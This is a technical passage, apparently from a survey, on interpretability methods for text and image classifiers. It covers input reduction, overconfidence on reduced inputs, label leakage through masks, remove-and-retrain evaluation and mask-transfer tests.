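| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

The first deletion removes "Broncos", so a reader can no longer tell which team the question is about, yet the model's confidence barely changes. A leave-one-out score would also give "Broncos" almost no importance. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the scoring, because the model answers just as confidently without the name. The last row also depends on the criterion. With the threshold of 0.7 that Carter and colleagues used for digits, the search would have kept "Where".

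A word's score can also change abruptly as other words are deleted. In another example, the question asks which company won free advertisement due to a QuickBooks contest. Feng and colleagues recomputed each word's leave-one-out score after every deletion and showed the scores as a heatmap. At the second step, "advertisement" was the most important word in the question. One deletion later it was the least important, and the search removed it next.

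They call this *second-order sensitivity*, meaning that a deletion hardly changes the output but greatly changes the scores of the other words. If f(S) is the model's confidence with the words in S, removing word j lowers the score of word i by

f(S) − f(S without i) − f(S without j) + f(S without i and j)

Suppose the four values are 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Removing j alone leaves the value at 0.9 but lowers the score of i from 0.4 to 0. This is the opposite of the "superb" and "wonderful" case, where masking one word made the other essential. Rescoring after each step handles both cases, but a word's score when the search deletes it can differ greatly from its score in the full input.

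### Overconfidence, a shortcut or an accident

Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right label on complete inputs, but never for low confidence on meaningless ones, so a fragment can get a confident answer for no good reason. They considered whether the SQuAD model had trained for too long, but versions saved earlier in training behaved similarly. Rescaling all of a model's confidences to match its accuracy on average wouldn't fix the problem, because it doesn't target the fragments.

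The model may instead have learned a real shortcut. Some words in SNLI hypotheses occur more often with certain labels, and classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone do better than chance. If hypotheses with "dancing" are usually contradictions in the data, the remainder helps predict the label even though it is a bad reason for it.

The surviving tokens may also be an artifact of the search, which checks the output at every step and keeps only deletions that preserve the prediction. A ten-word question has 1,023 non-empty fragments. If the model's predictions on fragments are erratic, a search may find one that happens to preserve the prediction, even though the model does not rely on that fragment when given the whole question.

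Giving the remainders to a classifier that the search did not use tests whether their labels depend on the quirks of a single model. Feng and colleagues did this with 150 SNLI remainders, 50 from each class, and a model of a different design. The second model gave the same label 81.3 percent of the time, whereas always giving one label would have matched a third of them. Quirks of a single model therefore explain few of these remainders. A harder test would be to run the search for a label that the model did *not* give the original input. If the search found remainders that were just as short, and the model labeled them just as confidently, their shortness would reflect the power of the search more than anything in the input.

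To distinguish a shortcut from overconfidence, one can count labels in held-out examples. Agreement between two models does not distinguish them, because both models learned from the same data. Suppose 45 percent of unseen hypotheses with "dancing" are contradictions, compared with 33 percent of all hypotheses. The word would then be a weak clue, and the model's confidence of 0.71 in the SNLI example would greatly overstate its strength. Both explanations can be true of the same fragment.

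In SQuAD, the paragraph stays intact when the question is reduced to "did", so that word may not be the reason for the answer. The model may give the same answer to any question about the paragraph, or with no question at all. Running it with an empty question would settle this, and a classifier needs the all-masked check for the same reason.

### Training the model to be unsure

If overconfidence is the problem, training might reduce it. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the whole training set and collected the remainders. They then continued training each model to do two things at once, to give high probability to the right label on full inputs and to spread its probability evenly on remainders. The quantity they maximised is

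Σ log f(y|x) + λ Σ H(f(·|x̃))

where x is a full input with true label y, x̃ is a remainder and λ sets the weight of the second sum. H is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally probable.

| Dataset | Words left, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | from 1.50 to 2.20 | from 85.71 to 85.72 |
| VQA | from 2.30 to 2.87 | from 61.61 to 61.54 |
| SQuAD | from 2.27 to 4.97 | from 77.41 to 78.03 |

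The question about Astor's money now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", with a confidence of 0.52. Human performance on the remainders rose from 31.72 to 51.61 on SQuAD and from 40.60 to 51.85 on VQA. The gains on SNLI were small, and accuracy on neutral pairs fell from 52.66 to 50.50. Workers preferred the new remainders to random cuts more often than before, although on VQA the share rose only from 61.60 to 61.88 percent.

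Accuracy on full inputs stayed the same after the extra training, so the models could do the task without being confident on the old fragments. This supports the overconfidence explanation, most clearly for SQuAD, but does not rule out shortcuts in SNLI, where two words were still enough.

As a control, Feng and colleagues trained for uncertainty on inputs cut at random to the same lengths. This improved neither accuracy nor the length of the remainders. Models trained on random masks did need larger sets on SNLI, but they learned to predict the true label from masked text, whereas the control taught uncertainty whatever the fragment contained. Random cuts may also rarely resemble the fragments a search finds. If so, the remedy works by correcting the particular weaknesses that the search exploits, and a different search might find others.

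### Pictures and newer language models

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* repeats the experiment with small photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Greedy elimination kept 5 percent of the pixels, about 51 out of 1,024. One network classified these subsets with 92.48 percent accuracy, compared with 92.52 percent for whole images. Four people shown such subsets scored 19.2 percent. The choice of pixels mattered, because the network's accuracy fell to 9.98 percent, about chance level, when the 5 percent were chosen at random.

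But pixels chosen for one network rarely worked for others. One network classified its own pixel sets with 94.8 percent accuracy, while three others, including a separately trained copy of the same design, got only 25.8 to 29.2 percent of them right. This is the opposite of the SNLI result, and suggests that many of the pixel sets work because of quirks in one trained network. New networks trained on the pixel sets still reached about the original accuracy, which the researchers take as proof of a real signal in the data. That may not follow, because the pattern of kept pixels may itself reveal the class.

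A small sufficient set may still be useful as a warning that an input has been misclassified. At every confidence threshold, misclassified pictures had smaller sets on average than correctly classified ones. The networks were also less confident about the misclassified pictures, which would normally suggest larger sets.

The closest repeat for language models is the prompt-shortening study by Alfageeh and colleagues, whose search deleted about two thirds of a worked example. The remaining text was less absurd than "did". The search deleted 72.6 percent of the notes on how consecutive prompts relate but only 42.6 percent of the labels that identify each prompt, so a large part of the template survived. They also gave the text that remained for each model to the five other models. With sampling randomness switched off, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output, and the output from those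 22 matched the expected formulas 78.1 percent of the time on average.

Short remainders did worst in this check. Those from Llama-3.3-70B, at about 29 tokens, scored below 50 percent on average with other models, and a 63-token remainder from Qwen-2.5-32b worked with none of them. A 90-token remainder from the much smaller gemma-2-9b scored 96.7 percent. When the search ran on Qwen-2.5-32b with some randomness, it left about 97 tokens, which scored 93.4 percent. The pattern is rough, based on six models and one worked example, but it is what one would expect if the last deletions fit the remainder to the quirks of the model being searched.

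Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, avoid search accidents by removing whole classes of words, such as all nouns, from every input. This rule does not depend on the model's output. They tested eight large language models and several fine-tuned classifiers. Without nouns, every system that answers directly kept 36 to 72 percent of its above-chance performance on MNLI. On ANLI, a similar dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models, the same systems kept 14 to 29 percent. The exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering. It kept 43 percent on MNLI and 38 percent on ANLI, on a smaller sample.

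The difference could come from memorised test items, since MNLI is old and widely copied. To rule this out, they created 368 new items from text written after 1 September 2026. Some followed MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75 percent) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57 percent). With only nouns and verbs left, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. This is good evidence that real shortcuts let current models keep their answers on damaged text. The absolute figures are less certain, because a single volunteer labelled most of the new items and the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

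The study also found that damaged inputs push language models towards one answer. With nouns removed from the inputs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 87 percent of MNLI items, up from 52 percent, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so for 96 to 99 percent of the items in three datasets. The favoured answer would distort the counts from a deletion search as a default label would. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all damaged items from its score on the current item, then picking the answer with the highest result. With that correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49 percent of its above-chance performance on MNLI instead of 22 percent.

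Overconfidence also persists. According to *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models often write that the information is insufficient and then give a wrong answer with high confidence. None of these studies repeats the 2018 human comparison, although TextAttack, an open-source library for testing language classifiers, includes an implementation of input reduction.

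### When the mask gives away the label

If the positions of the kept tokens reveal the label, the tokens themselves may carry no evidence for it. Suppose a program masks film reviews, half of them positive, keeping only the word at position 1 in each positive review and the word at position 2 in each negative one. Every review begins with "This film", so the kept word is always "This" or "film", and neither expresses an opinion. A classifier trained on these masked reviews can still be right every time, because the position of the kept word shows whether the review is positive.

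This requires a classifier that has learned the code. An ordinary classifier was not trained on such masks, so the risk is much lower for greedy elimination on a fixed model. The risk is greatest when one network chooses the tokens and another is trained alongside it to classify from them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) proves that if the input determines the label and there are no more labels than features, the best solution for such a pair keeps at most one feature per input. The choosing network does the classification and passes on the result through its choice of feature.

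This also happened in practice with L2X, an existing method of this kind. When L2X was trained to keep one pixel of each handwritten digit, the second network identified the digit with 96.0 percent accuracy, although a single pixel gives almost no information about which digit it came from.

To expose the code, they built EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on inputs with a random half of the features masked. Random masks have no connection with the label, so EVAL-X can learn how the visible pixels relate to the label but cannot learn the code. Its accuracy was 11.4 percent on the single pixels that L2X selected. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its classifier on random masks, and EVAL-X's accuracy on its selections was 86.7 percent. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on chest X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X an average of 3.57.

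A more direct test is to predict the label from the mask alone. One replaces every kept token with 1 and every masked token with 0, trains a small classifier on these rows, and tests it on new ones. In the film review example, this classifier would be 100 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, ran this test on images, with masks from standard attribution methods. An image classifier given only the masks reached almost 80 percent accuracy.

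They also separate the two sources of information. Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the masked input, and let I(A; B) be the mutual information, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The first term on the right is the information about the label that the kept tokens add once the mask is known, and the second is the information the mask alone provides about the label. The last is the information the mask would still add if the masked input were already known. If a special symbol marks each masked position, the mask is visible in the input, so the last term is zero and nothing is subtracted from the leaked information. In the film reviews, the masked input provides one bit about the label, all of it from the mask, so the equation is 1 = 0 + 1 − 0.

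A positive result shows that accuracy on the masked inputs may not come from the tokens, but it does not prove that the tokens are meaningless. Rong and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good method masks the object, and the location of the mask then gives the answer. In text, negative reviews might need more words ("not very good") than positive ones ("superb"), so the number of kept tokens would be a clue to the label.

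Hiding the mask is harder in text than in images. Rong and colleagues fill missing pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours, a method that *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes as applicable only to images. Even in images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that scores are still sensitive to the mask's shape. Deleting tokens from text hides their positions but not how many are missing.

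Leakage can also make a count too low. Suppose the first word of a review shows whether it is about a hotel or a restaurant, which determines which later positions matter. A jointly trained pair can omit that word, because the choice of later positions reveals the type of review. Jethani and colleagues tested this on established artificial datasets with such a feature. L2X kept the feature in only 24.3 to 61.5 percent of cases, while REAL-X always kept it. *Hide&Seek* (2026) calls such features "switch features" and extends the result to more general cases, with no limit on the number of labels. The sufficient subset training of Bassan and colleagues also trains the choice of tokens and the classification together, so its small sets should be checked in the same way.

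Greedy elimination on a fixed model has a milder version of the problem. It is designed to preserve one label, so it tends to remove the evidence against that label. In "a superb waste of film", a search that preserves "positive" would keep "superb" and discard "waste". *Don't be fooled* (2023) found that explanations computed for a chosen class can leak that class, so much that the selected features predict the label better than the full input does. Methods that use the probabilities of all labels did not show this. Greedy elimination could also use all the probabilities, by masking the token whose removal changes them least.

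### A token that can go may still have been used

Even a sound sufficient set can mislead about how the model reached its decision, because the model may have used a token that can be dropped once the answer is known. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) call this problem *hindsight bias* in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*

One example is a small network that decides whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s. For the row 8, 3, 1, 8, 5, 8, 1, the answer is yes, by three to two. A search for the smallest sufficient set returns a single 8, because a lone 8 also gets the answer yes. But the network is right more than 99 percent of the time, and it could not achieve that without counting both digits. So although one token is enough to produce the answer, it would be badly wrong to say that the network used only that token.

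The passage about the Broncos shows the same effect in a BERT model. When the search could also remove words from the paragraph, it discarded the question and kept almost nothing but the answer, "Stanford University". The model picks those two words when they are all it is given, but with the full paragraph it needs the question to choose between several places.

De Cao and colleagues respond with DiffMask, a masker trained to predict which tokens can be removed. At each layer of the model under study, a small network takes the vectors computed so far and classifies each token as keep or mask. A token is masked if the network at any layer classifies it as mask. A learned vector replaces the masked tokens, and the model, whose weights stay fixed, runs again on the result. Training minimises the number of kept tokens while keeping the new output close to the original one. Because one masker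 has to serve the whole dataset, it cannot search each input separately for a fragment that happens to preserve the output.

On the digit task, the masker could not drop any tokens using the input vectors alone, because the network had not yet compared the digits with the query. One layer later, it dropped everything except the 8s and 1s, so it kept five tokens in the row above instead of one. On the Broncos passage, it kept the question, the word "practice" and all the candidate places. It could drop one of the wrong candidates, the Santa Clara Marriott, only after 13 to 16 of BERT's 24 layers. For a BERT sentiment classifier, it masked 46.3 percent of the input tokens with no loss of performance.

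Sharing the masker across inputs is essential. When De Cao and colleagues fitted the masks to each input separately, the results again resembled those of the search. Vectors near the top layer may already contain the answer, so a masker that reads them has some of the hindsight it was meant to avoid. A token may also survive because the small voting network did not classify it as unnecessary. The number of tokens DiffMask keeps is therefore an estimate that depends on the masker and the layer, and it is not guaranteed to be minimal.

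Another test for hindsight, which doesn't require training a masker, is to change the dropped tokens instead of removing them. If the 3 and the 5 in the row of digits become 1s, there are four 1s and three 8s, and the answer changes. The network therefore had to read those two digits to determine that they could be dropped.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, applied this idea to sentence pairs. They took pairs whose label a classifier could guess from the hypothesis alone, and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. Models trained on full pairs could still follow the edited premise despite the strong cue in the hypothesis. The models were therefore using the premise, even though it was unnecessary for the original label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*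 (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. Some models still relied on one part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

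## Masking and retraining to see what the data still contain

A classifier may still label "a superb film, truly wonderful" positive after losing either "film" or "superb". "Film" may be useless for the task, while "superb" duplicates the evidence in "wonderful". Repeated rounds of elimination can reveal some duplicates as separate sufficient sets, but only those this classifier has learned to use. If positive reviews also tend to end in an exclamation mark and the classifier does not use it, masking will not show that the mark predicts the label.

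One can train a new model on the masked data to test how well the remaining tokens can predict the true label. The right measure is then accuracy rather than agreement, because the predictions are compared with the true label. The new model's accuracy is a lower bound, since a better model might predict the label more accurately from the same tokens.

### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to compare importance measures, which score how much each part of an input matters. They used photographs, so the parts are pixels instead of tokens.

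1. Train a network on the full images.
2. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the importance measure.
3. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour.
4. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
5. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after replacing random pixels.

A good measure should lower accuracy more than random choice does.

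Removing 90 percent of the pixels at random cut a network's ImageNet accuracy from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. About 13 of the 76 points lost therefore reflect information that the new networks could not recover, and the rest came from showing the original network images unlike its training data. Three common measures of pixel importance, including integrated gradients, looked effective without retraining but did worse than random selection when networks were retrained.

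Hooker and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends only on whether z is positive, and only the first four features contain z, because a is zero for the rest. All 16 features share the noise η, and each also has its own small noise ε. Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve features without z first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all twelve were gone.

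The original model, a least-squares fit, uses the twelve features to subtract shared noise from the other four. This noise is about ten times as strong as the signal, so the early fall correctly reflects the model's reliance on the twelve, though they treat it as a false alarm. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the other four alone, so the result after retraining is also correct, as a measure of what the data still contain.

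### Why duplicates spoil the test

Suppose a classifier relies on "superb" and ignores "wonderful", although the two words always occur together. A correct importance measure ranks "superb" first. But masking "superb" and retraining produces a classifier that uses "wonderful" and is just as accurate. Accuracy would also stay the same after masking "film", so the test cannot distinguish the correct measure from one that wrongly ranks "film" first.

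Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing several levels of masking, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last duplicate is masked. But the ranking comes from the original classifier, which doesn't use "wonderful", so the word may rank near the bottom and stay unmasked until almost everything else has been masked.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) solve this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* by recomputing importance. Their recursive version masks the top 10 percent of tokens, retrains, scores the remaining tokens with the new model, masks another 10 percent, and continues until no tokens remain. Once the new classifier depends on "wonderful", a correct measure ranks that word high and the next round masks it. Greedy elimination also rescores after every step, but it keeps the same model throughout. On the artificial data of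 Hooker and colleagues, the recursive version, unlike the original, matched the ideal removal order.

### What the recursive version found

Madsen and colleagues used eight datasets: film reviews (SST and IMDB), hospital records (for diabetes and anemia), SNLI, and three synthetic reading tasks (bAbI-1, bAbI-2 and bAbI-3) in which the answer depends on one, two or three sentences of a passage. They tested RoBERTa and a recurrent network (an LSTM) with an attention layer. They measured importance with the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and, for the LSTM only, attention weights. They replaced tokens with the MASK symbol, repeated every run with five seeds, and compared the results with random masking.

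They score each result by dividing the area between the performance curves for random masking and the importance measure by the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked. Suppose performance with 0, 50 and 100 percent of the tokens masked is 90, 80 and 50 for random masking, and 90, 60 and 50 for the measure. The areas are then 10 and 25, and the score is 40 percent. A negative score means the measure did worse than random masking.

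| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| IMDB | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Diabetes | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

Which measure was best depended on both the task and the model. Integrated gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, but was often worse. Attention weights, which many earlier studies had dismissed as explanations, were among the best measures for the LSTM on every dataset except SST.

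Recomputing importance mattered most for the diabetes records, which are long and repetitive. On those records, the gradient beat random masking only in the recursive version, so a study using the original version could have wrongly dismissed the gradient.

### Thirty tokens at once or ten in turn

Masking 10 percent at a time can still leave duplicates behind, because the same model scores all the tokens in a block. Madsen and colleagues checked this by masking one token per round for the first ten tokens. The figures below are for RoBERTa.

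| Dataset and measure | Nothing masked | First 10 percent masked at once | Ten tokens masked in turn | Everything masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI-3, gradient | 81 | 65 (about 30 tokens) | 30 | 18 |
| Diabetes, integrated gradients | 76 | 65 (about 51 tokens) | 55 | 45 |

On bAbI-3, masking about 30 tokens at once lowered performance by 16 points, from 81 to 65. Masking only ten tokens, one after another, lowered it by 51 points, to 30, which is about four fifths of the largest drop that masking could cause. The baseline of 81 is uncertain because RoBERTa's performance on this task varied a lot between seeds, but the gap between 65 and 30 is large. Anyone who masked tokens only in coarse steps would greatly overestimate how many must be masked before the task becomes hard.

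Step size can also reverse the ranking of importance measures. For the LSTM on IMDB, integrated gradients was the best measure with steps of 10 percent, but the worst over the first ten tokens with single steps. On the bAbI tasks, it went from worst to among the best. Part of the change may come from looking at only ten tokens instead of the whole curve. In both versions, the best measure depended on the task and the model. Single steps are clearly better for counting tokens, but they require much more training, because masking 512 tokens one at a time takes 512 rounds for each seed instead of ten.

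### Cost, and a different model

Even the original method needs importance scores for the whole training set and a new set of models at every masking level. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, notes that the computation required has kept such experiments small, but still counts them among the more defensible tests because they control for unfamiliar inputs.

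A more basic limit, shared with mask training, is that the retrained model is not the one under study. Madsen and colleagues say their test evaluates an architecture rather than one trained model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, adds that retraining does not directly assess the original explanation of a particular input. An auditor who wants to know why a filter blocked one message therefore learns little from retraining.

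Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid repeated training by running the recursive procedure on a single mask-trained model. With this method, integrated gradients scored 98.3 percent on bAbI-2, up from 42.0 percent with retraining. The two RoBERTa models were trained differently, so the higher score could come from a better test or from a model that is easier to explain.

### Masking can create new evidence

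Retrained models can also learn from clues that masking introduces. Both the shape of the mask and the remaining words can reveal the label. Suppose "bad" occurs in 90 negative reviews and in 10 positive ones ("not bad at all"). Masking the words that an importance measure identifies as evidence for the true label removes "bad" from the negative reviews but leaves it in the positive ones. A classifier retrained on the masked reviews can then learn that "bad" always means "positive".

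Madsen and colleagues suspect this effect on bAbI-3, where RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when they masked 60 percent of the tokens. They argue that such leaks can only make an importance measure look worse than it is. But the leak is a serious problem for measuring what the data contain, because the masking itself adds part of the measured information. Choosing the masked tokens without using the label, for example by removing all nouns, avoids this particular leak.

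In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the "bad" example and attribute much of the poor performance of standard measures to it. They propose *keeping* the highest-ranked features, masking the rest and then retraining. This is closer to testing for a sufficient set, and a duplicate among the masked features does no harm. They also propose retraining only the final classification layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the usual training time, which is about 100 times faster and leaves most of the original model unchanged.

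Their evidence is weaker than their argument, because they tested only images and judged a test partly by whether it ranks integrated gradients first, as theory predicts. Madsen and colleagues' results on text give little reason to expect that ranking. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels and found that it barely separated the measures, which is unsurprising if a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53 percent accuracy.

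The latest version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, from 2026, reports that blurring an importance map improved its remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the model. The likely reason is that blurred maps remove connected regions. On bird photographs, retrained networks reached 70.99 percent accuracy when random single pixels covering half the picture were missing, but only 28.15 percent when one random rectangle of the same area was missing. None of these studies has shown the same effect for text, but a measure that tends to mask whole phrases should be compared with random phrases as well as random words.

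### What a partial input can and cannot prove

The simplest retraining test is to remove the same part of every input and train a classifier on the rest, for example on only the hypotheses in SNLI. When Madsen and colleagues masked every token of the premise, the LSTM still got 67 percent right and RoBERTa 71 percent, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The hypotheses therefore contain strong clues to the label, though the estimate of how strong depends on the model.

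It is tempting to read a *low* score as a clean bill of health. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show why this is wrong. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the pair gives away the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
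| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so it is no use for predicting the label on its own. A classifier given both sentences can label every example correctly without using the meaning of either.

Real data have a milder form of the problem. A BERT classifier reached 88.28 percent accuracy on full SNLI pairs and 70.10 percent on hypotheses alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6 percent, which recovers a quarter of the 18-point difference. With "camera" as the added noun, the classifier correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because people in front of cameras usually smile. So when removing the premise lowers accuracy, the classifier may have been using the premise for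 shortcuts like this one rather than understanding it.

A high score from a model trained on partial inputs does not prove that a model trained on full inputs takes the same shortcut. RoBERTa was right on 76 to 90 percent of the edited pairs in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* for five of the six kinds of label change, and on 42 percent for the sixth, neutral pairs edited to become entailments.

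*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* uses a test that takes less work, replacing the premise with one from an unrelated pair. The right label is then almost always "neutral", so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Models trained on MNLI did so in only 47 to 82 percent of cases. Adding swapped pairs to the training data raised the rate for one model, T5-large, from 71.5 to 99.7 percent, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3 percent. The original pairs still contained the shortcuts, but the model relied on them much less.

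The same caution applies to newer benchmarks. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model that saw only the answer choices got 51 percent on MMMU Pro, which asks questions about images and gives ten choices for each question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models sometimes succeed without seeing the question by inferring what it was. Inferring the question takes skill, so even a real success on partial inputs doesn't necessarily mean that the data are flawed.

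### Which test to use

A trained model can be studied by changing its input while keeping its weights fixed, but answering a question about the data requires training a new model.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Which tokens are enough for this model's decision? | Mask the others and rerun the same model |
| Does this model respond to a certain part of the input? | Swap or edit that part and see whether the label changes |
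| Do the remaining tokens still predict the true label? | Mask the training and test data by a rule that ignores the label, then retrain |
| Is a token useless, or a duplicate of another? | Retrain with each masked alone and with both masked; duplicates cost accuracy only when both are gone |
| Does an importance measure find the evidence, including duplicates? | Use the recursive version, in steps as small as the budget allows |

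## Testing whether a mask found on one input works on another

Mask transfer applies the mask found on one input to another to test whether both inputs need tokens at the same positions. The test is quick to run, but high and low scores can each have several causes, and telling them apart takes several controls.

### The procedure

1. Choose a replacement that leaves the other tokens in their positions, such as the MASK symbol or blocked attention. Record the label the classifier gives when every token is masked.
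2. Group the inputs by length, and split each group at random into search inputs and test inputs.
3. Run greedy elimination on each test input, and take the positions of the last k surviving tokens as its kept positions. Use the same k for every input.
4. Count how many kept positions each pair of test inputs shares, and compare the average with chance.
5. Apply each test input's mask to other test inputs, and record agreement and accuracy.
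6. Repeat step 5 with the input's own mask, with random masks that also keep k positions, and with a dataset mask of the same size found on the search inputs.

Fixing k matters because the method of Carter and colleagues restores tokens until the model reaches a threshold, so the number of tokens it keeps varies between inputs. A mask that keeps more tokens would transfer better for that reason alone. Trying several values of k requires no further searches.

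A thousand test inputs of one length form 999,000 ordered pairs, but testing each input with twenty randomly chosen masks from other inputs is enough for a good average and takes only 20,000 runs. Pairs that share an input are not independent, so error bars should come from resampling the inputs rather than the pairs.

Finding the dataset mask takes the most computation. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* describes the search on images represented by 32 codes each. It masks each remaining position in turn across the whole validation set, removes the one whose masking lowers accuracy least, and repeats. Agreement can replace accuracy as the criterion. The search takes 528 passes through the data with 32 positions, and 131 million model runs with 512 positions and 1,000 search inputs.

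*How Much Can We Prune?* (Cho, Borse and colleagues, 2026) searches for one set of image tokens that lets a model answer many different questions about the same picture. At each step, the search draws a new random fifth of the questions and tries adding each remaining token, scoring it on only those questions. This took less computation than scoring on all the questions, and the resulting sets did better on questions the search had not used. A search for a dataset mask could similarly score positions on a new random fifth of the inputs at each step.

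### Overlap and chance

Two random sets of k positions among n share k²/n positions on average, because each position in the first set has a k/n chance of being in the second. For k = 5 and n = 100, the average is 0.25, and about 77 percent of such pairs share none. Zero overlap between two particular inputs therefore means very little.

Large sets have the opposite problem. Two random sets of 18 positions among 20 share 16.2 on average, or 90 percent of each set, which looks like strong agreement. In *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), Kuncheva corrects for this with the index

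I = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

where r is the number of shared positions. The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. If two sets of 18 among 20 share 17 positions, it is 0.44. If two sets of 3 among 10 share 2 positions, it is 0.52, although the uncorrected overlap is only 67 percent instead of 94.

Kuncheva's index requires sets of equal size. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, give a version for sets of different sizes, which also avoids comparing every pair. For M masks, let p_i be the share that keep position i, and let k̄ be the average number of positions kept. Then

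Φ = 1 − [(1/n) Σ s_i²] / [(k̄/n)(1 − k̄/n)], where s_i² = p_i(1 − p_i) · M/(M − 1)

The numerator measures how much the masks disagree about each position, and the denominator is the disagreement expected from random masks of the same sizes. When all the masks are the same size, Φ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. Nogueira and colleagues also derive confidence intervals, and suggest reading values below 0.40 as poor agreement and values above 0.75 as excellent. They developed the measure to compare the features a selection method picks from different samples of training data, so the cutoffs are only a rough guide for masks.

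### What to compare a borrowed mask with

Researchers who predict where people look in a picture have long faced a similar problem. People tend to look at the middle of any picture, so a prediction can score well without using the picture. *Bottom-up Attention, Models of* (2018), a review of models that make these predictions, describes a baseline called the permutation control, which uses the places where people looked in a different, randomly chosen picture as the prediction. A borrowed mask similarly applies the token positions found on one input to another input.

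*How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) puts predictions on a scale from 0, for a map built from where people looked in all the other pictures, to 100, for a map built from other people looking at the same picture. One can build a similar scale for masks. If A is the agreement with each kind of mask, then

T = (A_borrowed − A_random) / (A_own − A_random)

is 0 when a borrowed mask does no better than a random one, and 1 when it does as well as the input's own. The dataset mask can take the place of the borrowed one in the same formula. Suppose agreement is 58 percent with random masks, 66 with borrowed masks, 82 with the dataset mask and 98 with the input's own. Borrowed masks then score 0.2 and the dataset mask 0.6. Many inputs do need the same positions, but a mask found on a single input is a poor guide to which ones.

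Such a gap also appears when the dataset mixes several layouts. If the word that decides the label is at position 3 in half of the inputs and at position 15 in the other half, a one-token mask borrowed from another input keeps that word only half the time, while a dataset mask that keeps both positions always does.

An input's own mask has an advantage unrelated to position, because the search chose it to preserve that input's label. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) shows how large such an advantage can be when a program picks a few facts about a case to show to a person. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes, picking up to ten facts separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with a fixed selection. It also led to better decisions than showing all 43 facts, because the program could leave out misleading ones.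 Greedy elimination can likewise mask tokens that are evidence against the label. Borrowed masks and dataset masks can't do this for an input they were not fitted to, so they also can't leak its label.

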